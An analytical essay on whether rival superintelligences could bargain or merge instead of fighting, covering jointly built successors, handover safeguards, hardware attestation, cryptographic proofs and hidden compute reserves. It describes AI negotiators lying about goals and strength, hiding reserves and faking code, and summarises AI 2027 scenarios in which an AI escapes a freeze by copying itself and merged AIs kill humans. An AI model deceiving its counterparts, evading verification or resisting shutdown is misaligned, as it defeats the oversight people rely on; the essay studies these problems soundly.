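The participant who thought war wasteful suggested that the two AIs could instead fight over only 1 per cent of the universe, or simulate a war, after agreeing to accept the result. If losses were proportional to the stakes, each side would lose 0.001 in the small war instead of 0.1. The small war would also test each side's strength directly, whereas a simulation would need honest figures from both sides. But a party with a secret weapon would have to use it in the small war and lose the surprise, or hold it back and accept a smaller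 share. The loser might also refuse to honour the result.

The participant answered that a sufficiently rational agent can bind itself to an agreement, and that a way of thinking which predictably leaves agents worse off should not be called rational. This makes rational agents peaceful by definition but does not explain how two actual AIs would achieve peace. One objector suspected that a lack of information serious enough to make agents fight rather than bargain might also make them fight rather than agree to share information.

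The same participant held that AIs could share all their information and could bargain even if they started with different beliefs. An AI that thinks a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads makes the same choices as one that thinks the chance is 50 per cent but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads. The two can therefore treat their disagreement about the odds as a difference in what they want. But someone pointed out that this requires each AI to know the other's utility function, which is one of the things a liar would misstate.

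Offering a share to avoid war can also encourage an arms race. Suppose a benevolent AI will share the universe with a paperclip AI only if it would lose more by switching the paperclip AI off than by sharing. A commenter noted that the paperclip AI would then gain by making itself harder to switch off, for example by building weapons. The reply was that it need not build them, because the bargain could take into account what each side would have built. That works if both sides can estimate this correctly, but a weak party could bluff. The commenter said North Korea had done so by parading wooden missiles.

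Superintelligences might also fight even if war were bad for each of them as a whole. One participant noted that Fearon treats each state as a single actor, although the part of a state that chooses war may get most of the gains while others suffer most of the losses. The participant saw no reason to assume that a superintelligence would be more unified than a state.

Parties that cannot verify each other's claims also have options besides merging or fighting. Another participant observed that someone whose partner may be hiding information has to assume the worst and adjust the terms accordingly, which usually wastes some of the possible gains. The AIs could also divide the territory without either side knowing what the other wanted. They would still have to detect violations, though, and *AI and the Probability of Conflict* warns that this may be difficult. A sufficiently advanced AGI might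 be undetectable, which would make a non-aggression pact hard to enforce. AGIs would also cost almost nothing to copy, which could make war cheaper.

Turchin and Denkenberger do not predict that war is certain. They imagine two AIs that both want to benefit humans. If their goals match, one can switch itself off, and if their goals differ only in detail, they can merge. But if one suspects the other of lying about its goals and neither can prove its good faith, both arm themselves and may settle into a cold war. Turchin and Denkenberger call cold wars semi-stable because the fear of mutual destruction restrains both sides but close calls still happen. They think an accidental war between such AIs could be far more destructive than any nuclear war between humans.

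## The view that a jointly built successor makes most lies irrelevant

The optimists and the sceptics both assume that each negotiator has to look inside the other's mind. A few writers would avoid this by having the two AIs design a third, build it together and hand it everything they own. Anything the two had hidden in their own code would then stop mattering, because they would no longer be running.

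### Building a new mind in full view

Joint construction goes back to Dai and Tim Freeman, who both wrote to the SL4 mailing list. Freeman wanted a way for one AI, A, to prove to another, B, what source code it runs. In his proposal, A and B together supervise the making of a new machine that runs that code, and A then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down. B never inspects A or learns what code it ran before, and doesn't need to.

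Dai had already suggested in 2008 that merging AIs should check their successor during its construction. He later pointed out on LessWrong that Freeman's procedure needs only one change to become a merger, which is for B to shut down too and give its resources to the same machine. In the 2017 LessWrong thread on self-modification, a participant set out the process in four steps:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, using any means of communication.
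2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both originals shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

According to this participant, neither side would have to prove that it was rational, because the two could arrange the process so that any deviation by one side would help the other.

A jointly built successor is easier to inspect during construction than a rival's finished mind. The rival made its mind in private and had as long as it liked to decide where to hide things. Neither side controls the site where the successor is built, and each can veto any component it does not understand. If the thumbtack AI proposes a puzzling component, the paperclip AI can ask for a simpler one instead of working out whether the first hides anything. The successor might work less well as a result, but both sides would share that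 loss.

Watching might still miss a tampered part. A LessWrong commenter suggested a split-and-choose test, a method cryptographers use. Suppose the AIs build 100 copies of the successor, pick one at random to keep, and take the other 99 apart. If the thumbtack AI has tampered with one copy, there is a 1 per cent chance that they keep it. If it has tampered with two, they are certain to take at least one apart. The test works only if dismantling a machine exposes the tampering, and it can't reveal a flaw in the design that all the copies share.

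Nobody has done anything like this. When a critic objected that the procedure would take a lot of resources and might not be feasible for parties far apart, Dai agreed and said he was assuming the necessary technology would exist. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs could build their successor where their territories meet, but handing over a whole galaxy would take tens of thousands of years even at the speed of light.

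### When one side fails to hand over

The handover gives each side a chance to cheat. If the paperclip AI transfers its resources first, the thumbtack AI could keep its own and attack. A commenter in the 2017 thread made a similar point about the last step, when both AIs promise to shut down together but one can stay on. Transferring in 100 equal instalments would limit the loss to about one instalment, but some assets, such as privileges and obligations involving third parties, cannot be divided.

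Dai's safeguard is meant to eliminate the risk. A and B program the successor to carry out their agreement only if both transfer. If only one transfers, the successor acts exactly as that one would have acted.

As before, war is worth 0.5 to the paperclip AI and 0.3 to the thumbtack AI, and a 60–40 merger is worth 0.6 and 0.4. The table lists the paperclip AI's result first, then the thumbtack AI's.

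| | Thumbtack AI transfers | Thumbtack AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI transfers | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Paperclip AI holds back | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3 |

Suppose the paperclip AI transfers its resources to the successor and the thumbtack AI does not. The successor then fights as the paperclip AI would have, so both sides are in the same position as without a merger, and neither loses by going first. Once the paperclip AI has transferred, the thumbtack AI gets 0.4 if it transfers and 0.3 if it doesn't, so it transfers too.

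This safeguard would expose the paperclip AI's war plans, because a successor that can act exactly as the paperclip AI would has to contain them, and the thumbtack AI is watching the construction. A simpler rule avoids this by having the successor return the resources to the paperclip AI, which has not yet shut down. Under either rule, the successor has to know whether each side has handed over everything. One of Dai's critics pointed out that this requires some way to trust every entity that owes allegiance to either party. If the thumbtack AI secretly kept a tenth of its computers, the successor would treat the merger as complete.

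### Bargaining and enforcement

Another LessWrong comment divided any conflict into two problems, bargaining and enforcement. Bargaining means choosing among outcomes where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Enforcement means reaching the chosen outcome without anyone cheating. The commenter thought bargaining was hard, and that people had repeatedly failed to find a fair way to do it, partly because it is difficult to say where bargaining ends and extortion begins. The commenter called enforcement "easy enough for AIs" and thought joint construction was the simplest way to think about it.

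Dai sees enforcement as the bigger obstacle to cooperation among people. Large companies lose effort to shirking, monitoring to prevent it, and internal politics, and no one can enforce an agreement to stop. He also gives the example of a war in which country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. If the countries could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. Without enforcement, A would attack anyway after losing the roll, and B's chance of being conquered would rise to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

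In theory, joint construction would solve that problem as well as letting the players read each other's code. Contributors to LessWrong modelled it as a game in which each player submits a joint plan and a fallback. If the plans match, a joint machine carries out the plan; otherwise, each player carries out its fallback. Any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its threat point can then be an equilibrium, because the fallback limits a deviator to that point. Tennenholtz's programs, which read each other's code, can support the same outcomes. The players in the joint-machine model never inspect each other's minds, but the model assumes that the machine faithfully runs whatever they agreed.

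The parties also have to agree on something more complicated than a pair of weights. Suppose a successor maximises 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks, and the same matter could become either. Each unit of matter counts for more as a paperclip, so the successor would make no thumbtacks. The contributor proposed that the parties agree on a probability distribution over weights and then draw the actual weights at random. For example, the paperclip AI's goal could get all the weight with probability 0.6. An AI that values its items in proportion to their number values a 60 per cent chance of everything as much as a guaranteed 60 per cent share.

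The AIs can hold such a lottery without a trusted coin. Each submits a number from 0 to 99, and the successor adds them and keeps the last two digits. A result below 60 means paperclips. If the paperclip AI submits 37 and the thumbtack AI 85, the sum is 122, the result is 22, and paperclips win. As long as the paperclip AI picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever the thumbtack AI does. However, Dai noticed that an AI that saw the other's number before choosing could pick a winning one, so the parties would need some cryptographic way to seal their choices first. They should also hold the draw after the handover, when the loser has nothing left to withhold.

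None of this settles what odds the parties should agree on. When a sceptic objected that the setting did nothing to reduce bargaining, Dai agreed and said that he was "trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining". The sceptic then asked how there could be agreements without a solution to bargaining. Dai replied that he treated this as a separate problem and assumed that AIs had some way to reach agreements. Parties lie about their values and strength to get better terms, so these lies do their damage in bargaining, the problem he set aside.

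### Representatives built to be read

A related proposal deals with bargaining between minds too complicated to understand. Each side writes a small negotiator program that the other can easily reason about. The programs negotiate in an arena that reveals only their verdict. The original minds can stay opaque. A LessWrong commenter defending this idea argued that both sides would want to send readable, faithful negotiators, since an unreadable one would get worse terms.

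His opponent thought the obvious move was to cheat. A superintelligence could send a negotiator that was designed to extract the greatest concessions and did not know the superintelligence's true goals, then break the agreement later. The defender replied that whether the parties would respect the verdict was a separate problem, and accepted that it was the main difficulty with the scheme. Joint construction could help with that problem, because a successor that already held everyone's resources could carry out the verdict itself. But joint construction would not expose the false instructions. If the paperclip AI told its negotiator that any share below 70 per cent was worthless, the negotiator would honestly repeat this, and reading its code would confirm that it was honest.

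Economists have studied a version of this under the name strategic delegation. If a company judges its manager by whether the firm stays in the market rather than by profit, rivals will expect the manager to respond differently to threats. Leskelä points out that the rivals must already believe that the manager has these incentives. A delegate as complex as the AI that sent it may also be no easier to understand than that AI. She suggests training a delegate for one negotiation only, in front of an observer who can see the details of the training. Carrying out the deal would presumably still require a more general agent, and the observer would have to trust that agent too.

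*Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure that would let people trade with partially misaligned AIs, applies the idea to a developer and its own AI. The AI might have to admit that it is misaligned to get a deal, and the developer might have to describe its security measures. Either could then walk away and use what it had learned. *Agenda* proposes a "negotiation box" in which a trusted delegate represents each side. The box protects secrets during the talks, which would also matter to two superintelligences, but it does not ensure that what the delegates say about their principals is true.

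### An arbitrator stronger than either party

Agents can also jointly build an inspector, such as the arbitrator Leskelä proposes for AIs that cannot read each other. It would have far more computing power than any of them and probably no goals of its own. She thinks that if several agents of similar ability build it together, they can be fairly confident that none of them has secretly biased it. An arbitrator that only verifies may be easier to accept than one that punishes, although she would add a minimal rule against using it for extortion.

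The balance between concealment and scrutiny assumes that the liar and the inspector are equally capable, and a jointly built successor acting as arbitrator breaks that assumption. If the inspector becomes more capable while the liar stays the same, the detection rate should rise, at least for lies that leave traces in whatever the inspector can examine.

In the earlier example, a goal is hidden in a combination of three parts of a mind. If the mind has 100 parts and an equal inspector can check a tenth of the combinations, an arbitrator would need ten times the inspector's power to check them all in the same time. If the mind and the inspector both doubled in size, the arbitrator would need about 41 times the power of the larger inspector, and after another doubling about 164 times. Leskelä expects that an arbitrator would have to keep growing as the agents it judges expand, and that it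 could collect the resources for this from those who benefit. In this example, it would have to grow much faster than they do.

Two equal rivals could not build such a machine outright, because their combined computers have only twice the power of one side's. They would have to run the pooled machine for longer. If an equal inspector could check a tenth of the combinations in a year, the pooled machine would need five years to check them all. The first doubling would raise that to about 20 years, and the second to about 82. Minds with plans for a galaxy might accept that delay. But they would have to hand over nearly all their computers before either had any assurance about the other, and a party that had hidden some of its computers would be much stronger than its rival while the pooled ones were busy.

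Merging would also have to save the parties more than the arbitrator uses up. In the running example, avoiding war saves 0.1 for each side, so an arbitrator that used up more than 0.2 of the prize would not be worth building. Leskelä thinks the need for one might eventually pass, because once the agents had made most of their valuable commitments, they could be locked into a fairly cooperative arrangement and run the arbitrator much less.

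### Whether the problem has only moved

A critic on LessWrong argued that getting two AIs to trust a successor is the original problem in another form, because they would have to trust code and simulations of that code instead of each other's promises, which makes deception only a bit harder. A defender replied that an AI inspecting a rival on the rival's territory faces an opponent with every advantage, whereas on neutral ground both AIs have equally little control and equally little to lose to spies.

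The defender seems right about the successor itself, but how much it helps to look for deception there, instead of in the parties' own minds, depends on whether the parties can understand what they are building. The example of a hidden combination applies to the new mind too if it has to be as tangled as the old ones. Leskelä also has in mind several builders, not two. If one of two builders plants a flaw, only the other can notice it, and the other is no more capable than the first.

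To trust a jointly built successor, two AIs would need to know what they wanted from it, as well as that neither had sabotaged it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, an AI called Agent-4 sets out to design a successor that shares its values and finds that it does not know which of its many conflicting drives are its real goals. It puts off most of the question and builds the successor, Agent-5, around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Two AIs that both planned to shut down could not put it off in this way, since neither would be there to be asked later. They would have to decide what they wanted and write it down before the handover.

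The critic's other objection was that a party could build a second successor in secret, or only pretend to shut down. The defender answered that the joint successor would outcompete any original that stayed on. Whether it would depends on how much the original kept and when it attacked. The critic thought a party might gain by attacking while the cooperators were busy making paperclips. The defender also compared the successor with the United Nations, which states set up and fund to serve their joint purposes, and the critic replied that the United Nations had never stopped a war. The United Nations also lacks the third step of the merger, because its member states kept their armies.

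### Mergers in the AI 2027 scenarios

In one ending of *AI 2027*, rival AIs merge in a way that resembles joint construction. In 2029 the United States and China reach an apparent peace agreement with the help of their AIs, but the real compromise is between the two sides' superintelligences. A single new system, Consensus-1, inherits the distorted values of both and later kills almost all humans. The story is about people losing control and offers little evidence on whether two such AIs could check each other's honesty.

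AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant of the scenario, describes a looser merger. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with Deep-1, the leading Chinese AI. To stop either from defecting, they form a joint entity of hundreds of thousands of copies of both. They build no new mind, and neither shuts down. When Agent-4's hosts later decide to freeze it, it sends copies of itself to computers around the world. Consensus-1 also appears in this version, as a kind of police force. A reader commenting on the piece explained that Consensus-1 would hold Agent-4 to 25 per cent of the resources of space and Deep-2, the renamed Deep-1, to 50 per cent. Because the parties go on existing, something has to keep enforcing the shares, which would be unnecessary if they shut down.

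### Setting the weights

Joint construction begins after the parties have agreed on a design, and by then a lie about values may already have worked. Someone objected to Dai that an AI's goals might be spread through a neural network in a way that is hard to write down. Dai replied that, without writing the goals down, the AIs could isolate the parts of each network that encode them and train the successor on a weighted average of the outputs. But he conceded that to determine the weights "they probably do need to look inside the neural networks somehow". He added that AIs whose goals were easy to separate out might outcompete the others because they could merge.

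But the numbers in a utility function have no natural unit. An AI that scores each thumbtack as ten points behaves just like one that scores it as one. The difference matters in a weighted sum, where 0.4 × 10 is more than 0.6 × 1, so the successor would make only thumbtacks. The parties could agree to put both functions on a common scale, with war at 0 and the best possible outcome at 1. That would correct for exaggerated units, but a party could still lie about how much it minds war or how small a share would satisfy it.

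Lies about strength raise the same difficulty, because the weights are supposed to reflect strength and the successor cannot correct the weights if it receives false figures. To avoid this, a party could disclose its advantage in return for a commitment to better terms, or the parties could let the successor set the weights after the handover, when it has everyone's records. A participant in the 2017 thread thought the parties would have to create a merged superintelligence just to start bargaining, because each would need proof that a neutral judge controlled everything relevant. That judge would have to detect lies in the records it received, as Leskelä's arbitrator would.

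Of the four claims a negotiator could fake, joint construction deals best with the one about the successor, because both sides can check the successor as they build it. Joint construction also makes the code of the original minds irrelevant once they have shut down, but it still matters whether they kept anything back. Claims about strength and about the shape of a party's goals are as easy to fake as before, and they determine how much each side gets.

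## Whether the code on show is the code that runs

An inspector needs to know that the file it has received is the program that controls the rival's machines. This applies to any deal that leaves both AIs running, and to a deal to build a joint successor until that successor has taken over. Most work on programs that read each other's code assumes that the file is the running program.

The thumbtack AI could let the paperclip AI examine its own negotiating machine, with nothing on that machine faked, while a larger and quite different AI gave the orders from somewhere else. So the paperclip AI has to establish both that the machine runs a given program and that nothing else acts for the same owner. This means accounting for every copy, including dormant ones that will start on a set date.

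Engineers have made progress on the first task, mostly to protect data on rented computers or to prepare for a treaty limiting AI. Their inspectors are people who live on the same planet as those they inspect and usually use chips from the same supplier. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with such a treaty, warns that inspectors may find it hard to be confident "they are seeing the true code being run".

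### Reading the machine's memory

The most direct method is to attach instruments to the running hardware, copy its memory and identify the program there. This assumes that the instruments reach all the memory and that the hardware returns its true contents. A rival that designed its own chips could have built them to return a harmless program whenever someone reads the memory.

Security researchers have tried to check untrustworthy hardware by timing its answers. In SWATT, the inspector sends a random order in which the device must read its memory and compute a checksum, a short number that depends on everything it reads. A device that has altered part of its memory has to work around the altered part, so it takes noticeably longer to answer. But a second computer that holds the original contents can supply the right answers on time. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle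 Attackers* (2019) notes that related protocols commonly assume the device gets no outside help. According to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), every earlier security proof for a protocol without special hardware assumed an isolated device.

An inspector standing next to the machine can limit how far away a helper could be by demanding each answer within a microsecond. Light covers only 300 metres in that time, and the question has to travel out and the answer back, so any helper must be within 150 metres. This does not rule out a helper inside the casing.

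samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes a less ambitious test. The inspector sends enough random numbers to fill the machine's whole memory, then asks for them back. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a machine that returns them all had no room for anything else. The test says nothing about what the machine ran before, but it leaves an empty machine on which both sides can load the agreed program. In an early trial by Amodo Design, an engineering firm, wiping one rack of servers took about 24 hours and, on one reading of the results, left more than 100 terabytes that the wipe could not reach. Two AIs planning for a galaxy could wait a day. But 100 terabytes would hold about a hundred copies of a neural network with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), at one byte each.

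### Signed reports from the chip

Many current processors can set up a trusted execution environment, a region of the machine that the owner's other software cannot read or change. When a program starts there, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that traces to the manufacturer. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes, so a distant party can check what the machine has loaded before trusting it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes such a system covering the main processor, the AI chips and the links between them.

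A valid report proves that a chip with a genuine key started the stated program, provided that the manufacturer is honest and has kept its keys safe, and that nobody has tampered with the chip. The assumption of no tampering is a poor fit for a negotiation between rivals. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trend has been towards designs that barely slow the machine, even if they are less resistant to physical attack. Customers therefore depend on the cloud company to guard the building, but in a merger the party under inspection would be the one guarding it.

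Most work on these systems does not defend against such an owner. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for certifying properties of large AI models, excludes physical tampering and swapped chips from the threats it covers. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that researchers have repeatedly broken trusted environments, including Nvidia's at low cost, and that Nvidia treats advanced physical attacks as out of scope. *TEE Anchor* (2026) does cover physical attacks, but it relies on an organisation to endorse the machines, and two rival superintelligences have no such organisation.

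A signed report also omits the machine's location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes, so a rival could keep one machine running the declared code just to show visitors. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending the checks to a whole building, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view and verifiable controls on who enters. Two AIs from different galaxies would have no manufacturer that both trusted, so they would have to make the chips together. This is joint construction again, though of something much simpler than a mind.

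### Proofs that a program produced an output

Cryptography can replace trust in a manufacturer with trust in mathematics. The owner publishes a hash that commits it to one program, and can then prove that this program produced a certain output from a certain input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the program.

Proving an AI model's computation still takes an enormous amount of time. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that takes about 2,646 seconds for each token (a word or piece of a word) written by a fairly small model. Another needs 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove each step of a slightly larger model, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of preparation and 19 days of proving. Faster methods check less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the owner commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds,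 compared with 388 seconds for a full proof, and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

Partial checks can be strong if the inspector chooses them after the owner has committed to its answers. Suppose the thumbtack AI publishes hashes of a million steps of its reasoning and has cheated in one step out of every thousand. The paperclip AI then picks 5,000 steps at random and demands proof of each. Its chance of hitting at least one false step is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Being clever helps the thumbtack AI very little, because it has to fix its answers before it learns which steps the paperclip AI will check.

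A deceptive negotiator could still win with mathematics that its rival lacks. Common hash functions are safe only because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, and a superintelligence that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret. Proof-checking software can also have faults. Tristan Stérin used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for them in Rocq, a widely used proof checker, and found seven ways to make it accept an invalid proof. Each negotiator could reduce that danger by writing its own checker.

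Even a perfect proof covers only the computation it describes. The thumbtack AI could run the agreed program, prove every step, and ignore the results. To prevent this, the parties might require each order to a factory or spacecraft to carry a proof that the agreed program issued it. But the inspector would then need to know that the factory or spacecraft accepts no other orders, which is again a claim about hardware.

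### Logs and training histories

Logs are meant to record everything a group of computers does. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes devices that tap a data centre's network cables. The inspector receives only signed hashes of the traffic, and the owner keeps the traffic itself. Later the inspector picks random parts of the record, and the owner must submit them to a secure facility for checking.

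A log of this kind can show that what entered and left the building fits the declared program. For this to work, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says the taps must intercept all or almost all communication. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), another design for recording traffic, excludes undeclared computers from its scope.

A record of how a mind was made could supply a different kind of evidence. Most AI developers now train a neural network by adjusting it in many small steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) recounts that proof-of-learning began from the idea that a developer should be able to prove, with evidence gathered during training, that a particular training process took place. Statistical tests on the finished network are a poor substitute because they cannot reliably show whether training used a given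 piece of data.

*PoLO* (2025) reports that forging a training record under its scheme takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources of making an honest one. That may deter a company that wants to steal credit for a model, but it would hardly deter an AI that had centuries to prepare and a share of the universe to win.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) allows for a malicious trainer and moves the burden of trust from the compute-heavy training run to some hashing steps that take little compute. But it relies on a trusted verifier that has the full starting state of the training. When two AIs meet for the first time, neither can have such a verifier for the other, whose training ended long before. A signed report or a proof would also have to link a true training history to the AI now in charge.

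### Showing that nothing else is running

All these methods give evidence that a certain computation took place. Showing that no other computation took place is harder, because the inspector must know how much the owner could have computed and account for all of it. For sites that the owner has declared, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests measuring the electricity that reaches each server to estimate the hours its chips have worked, and comparing this with the declared workload. It also warns that an owner might fit a workload into fewer chip-hours while keeping its outward signature the same, which would free some chip time for secret computation.

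A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of how AIs could see each other's code proposed using up the other side's spare computing capacity instead. If the other side has capacity *A* and the agreed program needs *B*, it would have to do work that occupies the remaining *A* − *B*. The work should be hard to do but easy to check. Cryptocurrencies already use such a puzzle, in which a computer tries variants of a message until one has a hash that begins with, say, many zeros. Finding a suitable variant may take trillions of attempts, but it can be checked by computing a single hash.

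Suppose the thumbtack AI declares a capacity of 100 units and the agreed program needs 60. The paperclip AI sets puzzles meant to use the other 40. But the thumbtack AI really has 110 units, and it has found ways to run the agreed program with 54 and solve the puzzles with 20. It then has 110 − 54 − 20 = 36 units free, about a third of its true capacity, while passing every check.

The proposer's answer to such tricks was to make the other side standardise its hardware. That would limit secret shortcuts on the declared machines, but the extra 10 units could be anywhere.

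Monfared and colleagues tested a related idea on an Nvidia T4 chip by timing hash puzzles while an AI model ran alongside. A model occupying about 9 gigabytes of memory delayed the answers more than one occupying 2 gigabytes. Since a chip's matrix units can be idle while its memory is busy, they designed separate puzzles for different parts of the chip. Another test stores random data in the chip's fast memory and queries it at unpredictable times. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room, the answer comes late.

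They describe the results as heuristic indicators of use and do not claim that these would hold up against a determined cheat. Their method for identifying hardware can distinguish chip models but not two chips of the same model. An owner with a second, undeclared chip of the same model could therefore use it to solve the puzzles instead.

Filling spare capacity with puzzles also leaves a party exposed. If each side declares 100 units and one hides another 10, the cheat normally has 110 units to the other's 100. But while all the declared machines are working on puzzles, the cheat has 10 free units and the other side has none. The contributor acknowledged this danger and could picture the scheme working only for short periods, such as a tense negotiation, or between a lord and vassals whom the lord protects in return. That leaves equals with short tests, which show only what was running at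 the time.

### The hidden reserve

A hidden reserve defeats all of these methods because they start from a machine that the inspector can reach. It also defeats Dai's safeguard for the handover. The liar only has to leave the reserve out, without forging anything, so the inspector has no particular object to examine.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar view about enforcing AI treaties in *How to Catch a GPU*. They divide enforcement into keeping control of known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as violations come to need less computing power. If it fails, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

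Heat and electricity use reveal large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by their cooling equipment. At a tenth of that size the coolers look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single analysis, in which an automated classifier found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Searching among smaller sites also produces false alarms. If there are 30,000 data centres of at least 0.1 megawatts, the top of the range they quote, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them would flag about 300 honest sites in a search for one hidden one.

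Their figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one way to hide, a cluster of 100,000 chips on the seabed. The sea would disperse the heat, so satellites would probably miss the cluster except in shallow, calm water, and listening for it would work only slightly better. Building it would be much more conspicuous, because only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs. Upkeep would also be difficult, since a training run on 16,384 chips at Meta suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites or ones disguised as ordinary industry more likely.

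Supply chains can limit how much computing power stays hidden. Public research has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips made so far to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that it could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million. *Additional research for plan a* quotes an estimate that China, with a year's preparation before a proposed deal on AI, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This limit depends on a handful of companies making nearly all the chips. Two superintelligences that build their own factories would have no common supplier whose records they could check.

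Two AIs that developed on the same planet might compensate with shared history, such as years of trade records and observations of each other's building work. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs would have only their telescope records. These have some value as evidence because a rival cannot alter light that has already left its galaxy, though it could have hidden its work at the time if it expected to be watched.

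For negotiators of this size, heat would be good evidence of a large reserve in use. A computer turns almost all the energy it consumes into heat, and one running on 1 per cent of the Sun's output would give off about 30 million times as much heat as the Earth radiates. The owner might aim the heat away from its rival's instruments, if it knew where they all were. A dormant reserve, such as a stored copy or an unused weapon, gives off almost no heat, and only a record of everything its owner ever built would reveal it.

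### Who gains from greater intelligence

Experiments could answer part of this. Engineers could build a chip under the supervision of two rival groups, hand it to one of them, and see whether that group can make the chip sign a false report. For hidden reserves, one team could conceal a cluster while another searched for it, and they could repeat the exercise at several levels of skill and budget. Recording the detection and false-alarm rates each time would show directly how they change with skill and budget. Koopmanschap and Barten also call for research on whether there is a facility size below which no detection method works.

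I expect greater ability on both sides to favour the inspector when it is checking a known machine, at least if it can demand proofs and choose which steps to check. The main exception is a secret breakthrough in mathematics.

Whether physical search gets easier as both sides advance depends on how small a reserve is worth hiding. Better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power that a given task needs, so the same threat gives off less heat and fits in a smaller space. Better instruments make a reserve easier to find, and a growing civilisation can build more of them. If a reserve has to be a fixed share of everything both sides own, say 1 per cent, it grows along with them and becomes easier to find. If a single container is enough at any scale, the searcher has to check more and more places for an object that stays the same size or shrinks.

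A small reserve would start far behind a successor that held everything else, and it would give off heat as it grew. It would therefore threaten a merger mainly if a small force could do enormous damage, as with Alexander's vacuum collapse. Nobody yet knows whether any such weapon is physically possible.

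## Whether values can be read from a mind its owner prepared

Suppose the thumbtack AI has handed over its true code and has nothing hidden elsewhere. The paperclip AI wants to know whether its rival really regards any merger weight below 70 per cent as worthless, as it claims. The thumbtack AI had centuries to prepare that code, and several results in computer science suggest that a careful owner could make such a question impossible to answer. Most of these results concern code that the owner was free to write however it liked, so much depends on whether the inspector can insist on a different kind of code.

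### No test works on every program

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. Examples are always stopping and never printing an odd number. The theorem shows that no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has such a property. Working towards thumbtacks is one of these properties, so no procedure can recognise it in every program.

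*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, sketches the proof. No procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe if and only if P stops. A perfect detector of unsafe programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

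CSER was replying to a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues that concluded nobody could ensure the safety of a superintelligence. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* applies the same reasoning to AIs that study each other. According to the post, an agent could not reliably learn from another's source code how it makes decisions, or even learn this about itself.

Both conclusions go too far, because the theorem only rules out a method that works on every program. A program that prints one sentence and stops is easy to predict. As CSER points out, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. The forum comment *design implement and verify* describes a program that adds two numbers correctly only if some unrelated computation runs forever. Nobody can sort all such programs into good and bad adders, but someone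 building a calculator needs only one program that adds.

The same comment notes that the theorem no longer applies if the programs have to fit inside the universe, because a finite machine has a finite number of states to check. But that number can still be far too large. A mind that reacts to messages of just 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Methods that avoid trying every input also have limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of one common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. A 2026 result shows that the problem is much harder for a simplified form of the transformer, the design behind current language models, where the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. These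 are worst cases, but a liar writes its own code and can choose a bad case on purpose.

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no check covering an unlimited range of situations can be sound, complete and tractable, although any two are possible. A sound check never passes a bad system, a complete check never fails a good one, and a tractable check finishes in a reasonable time. If Agarwal is right, a quick inspection that catches every liar must have some false alarms.

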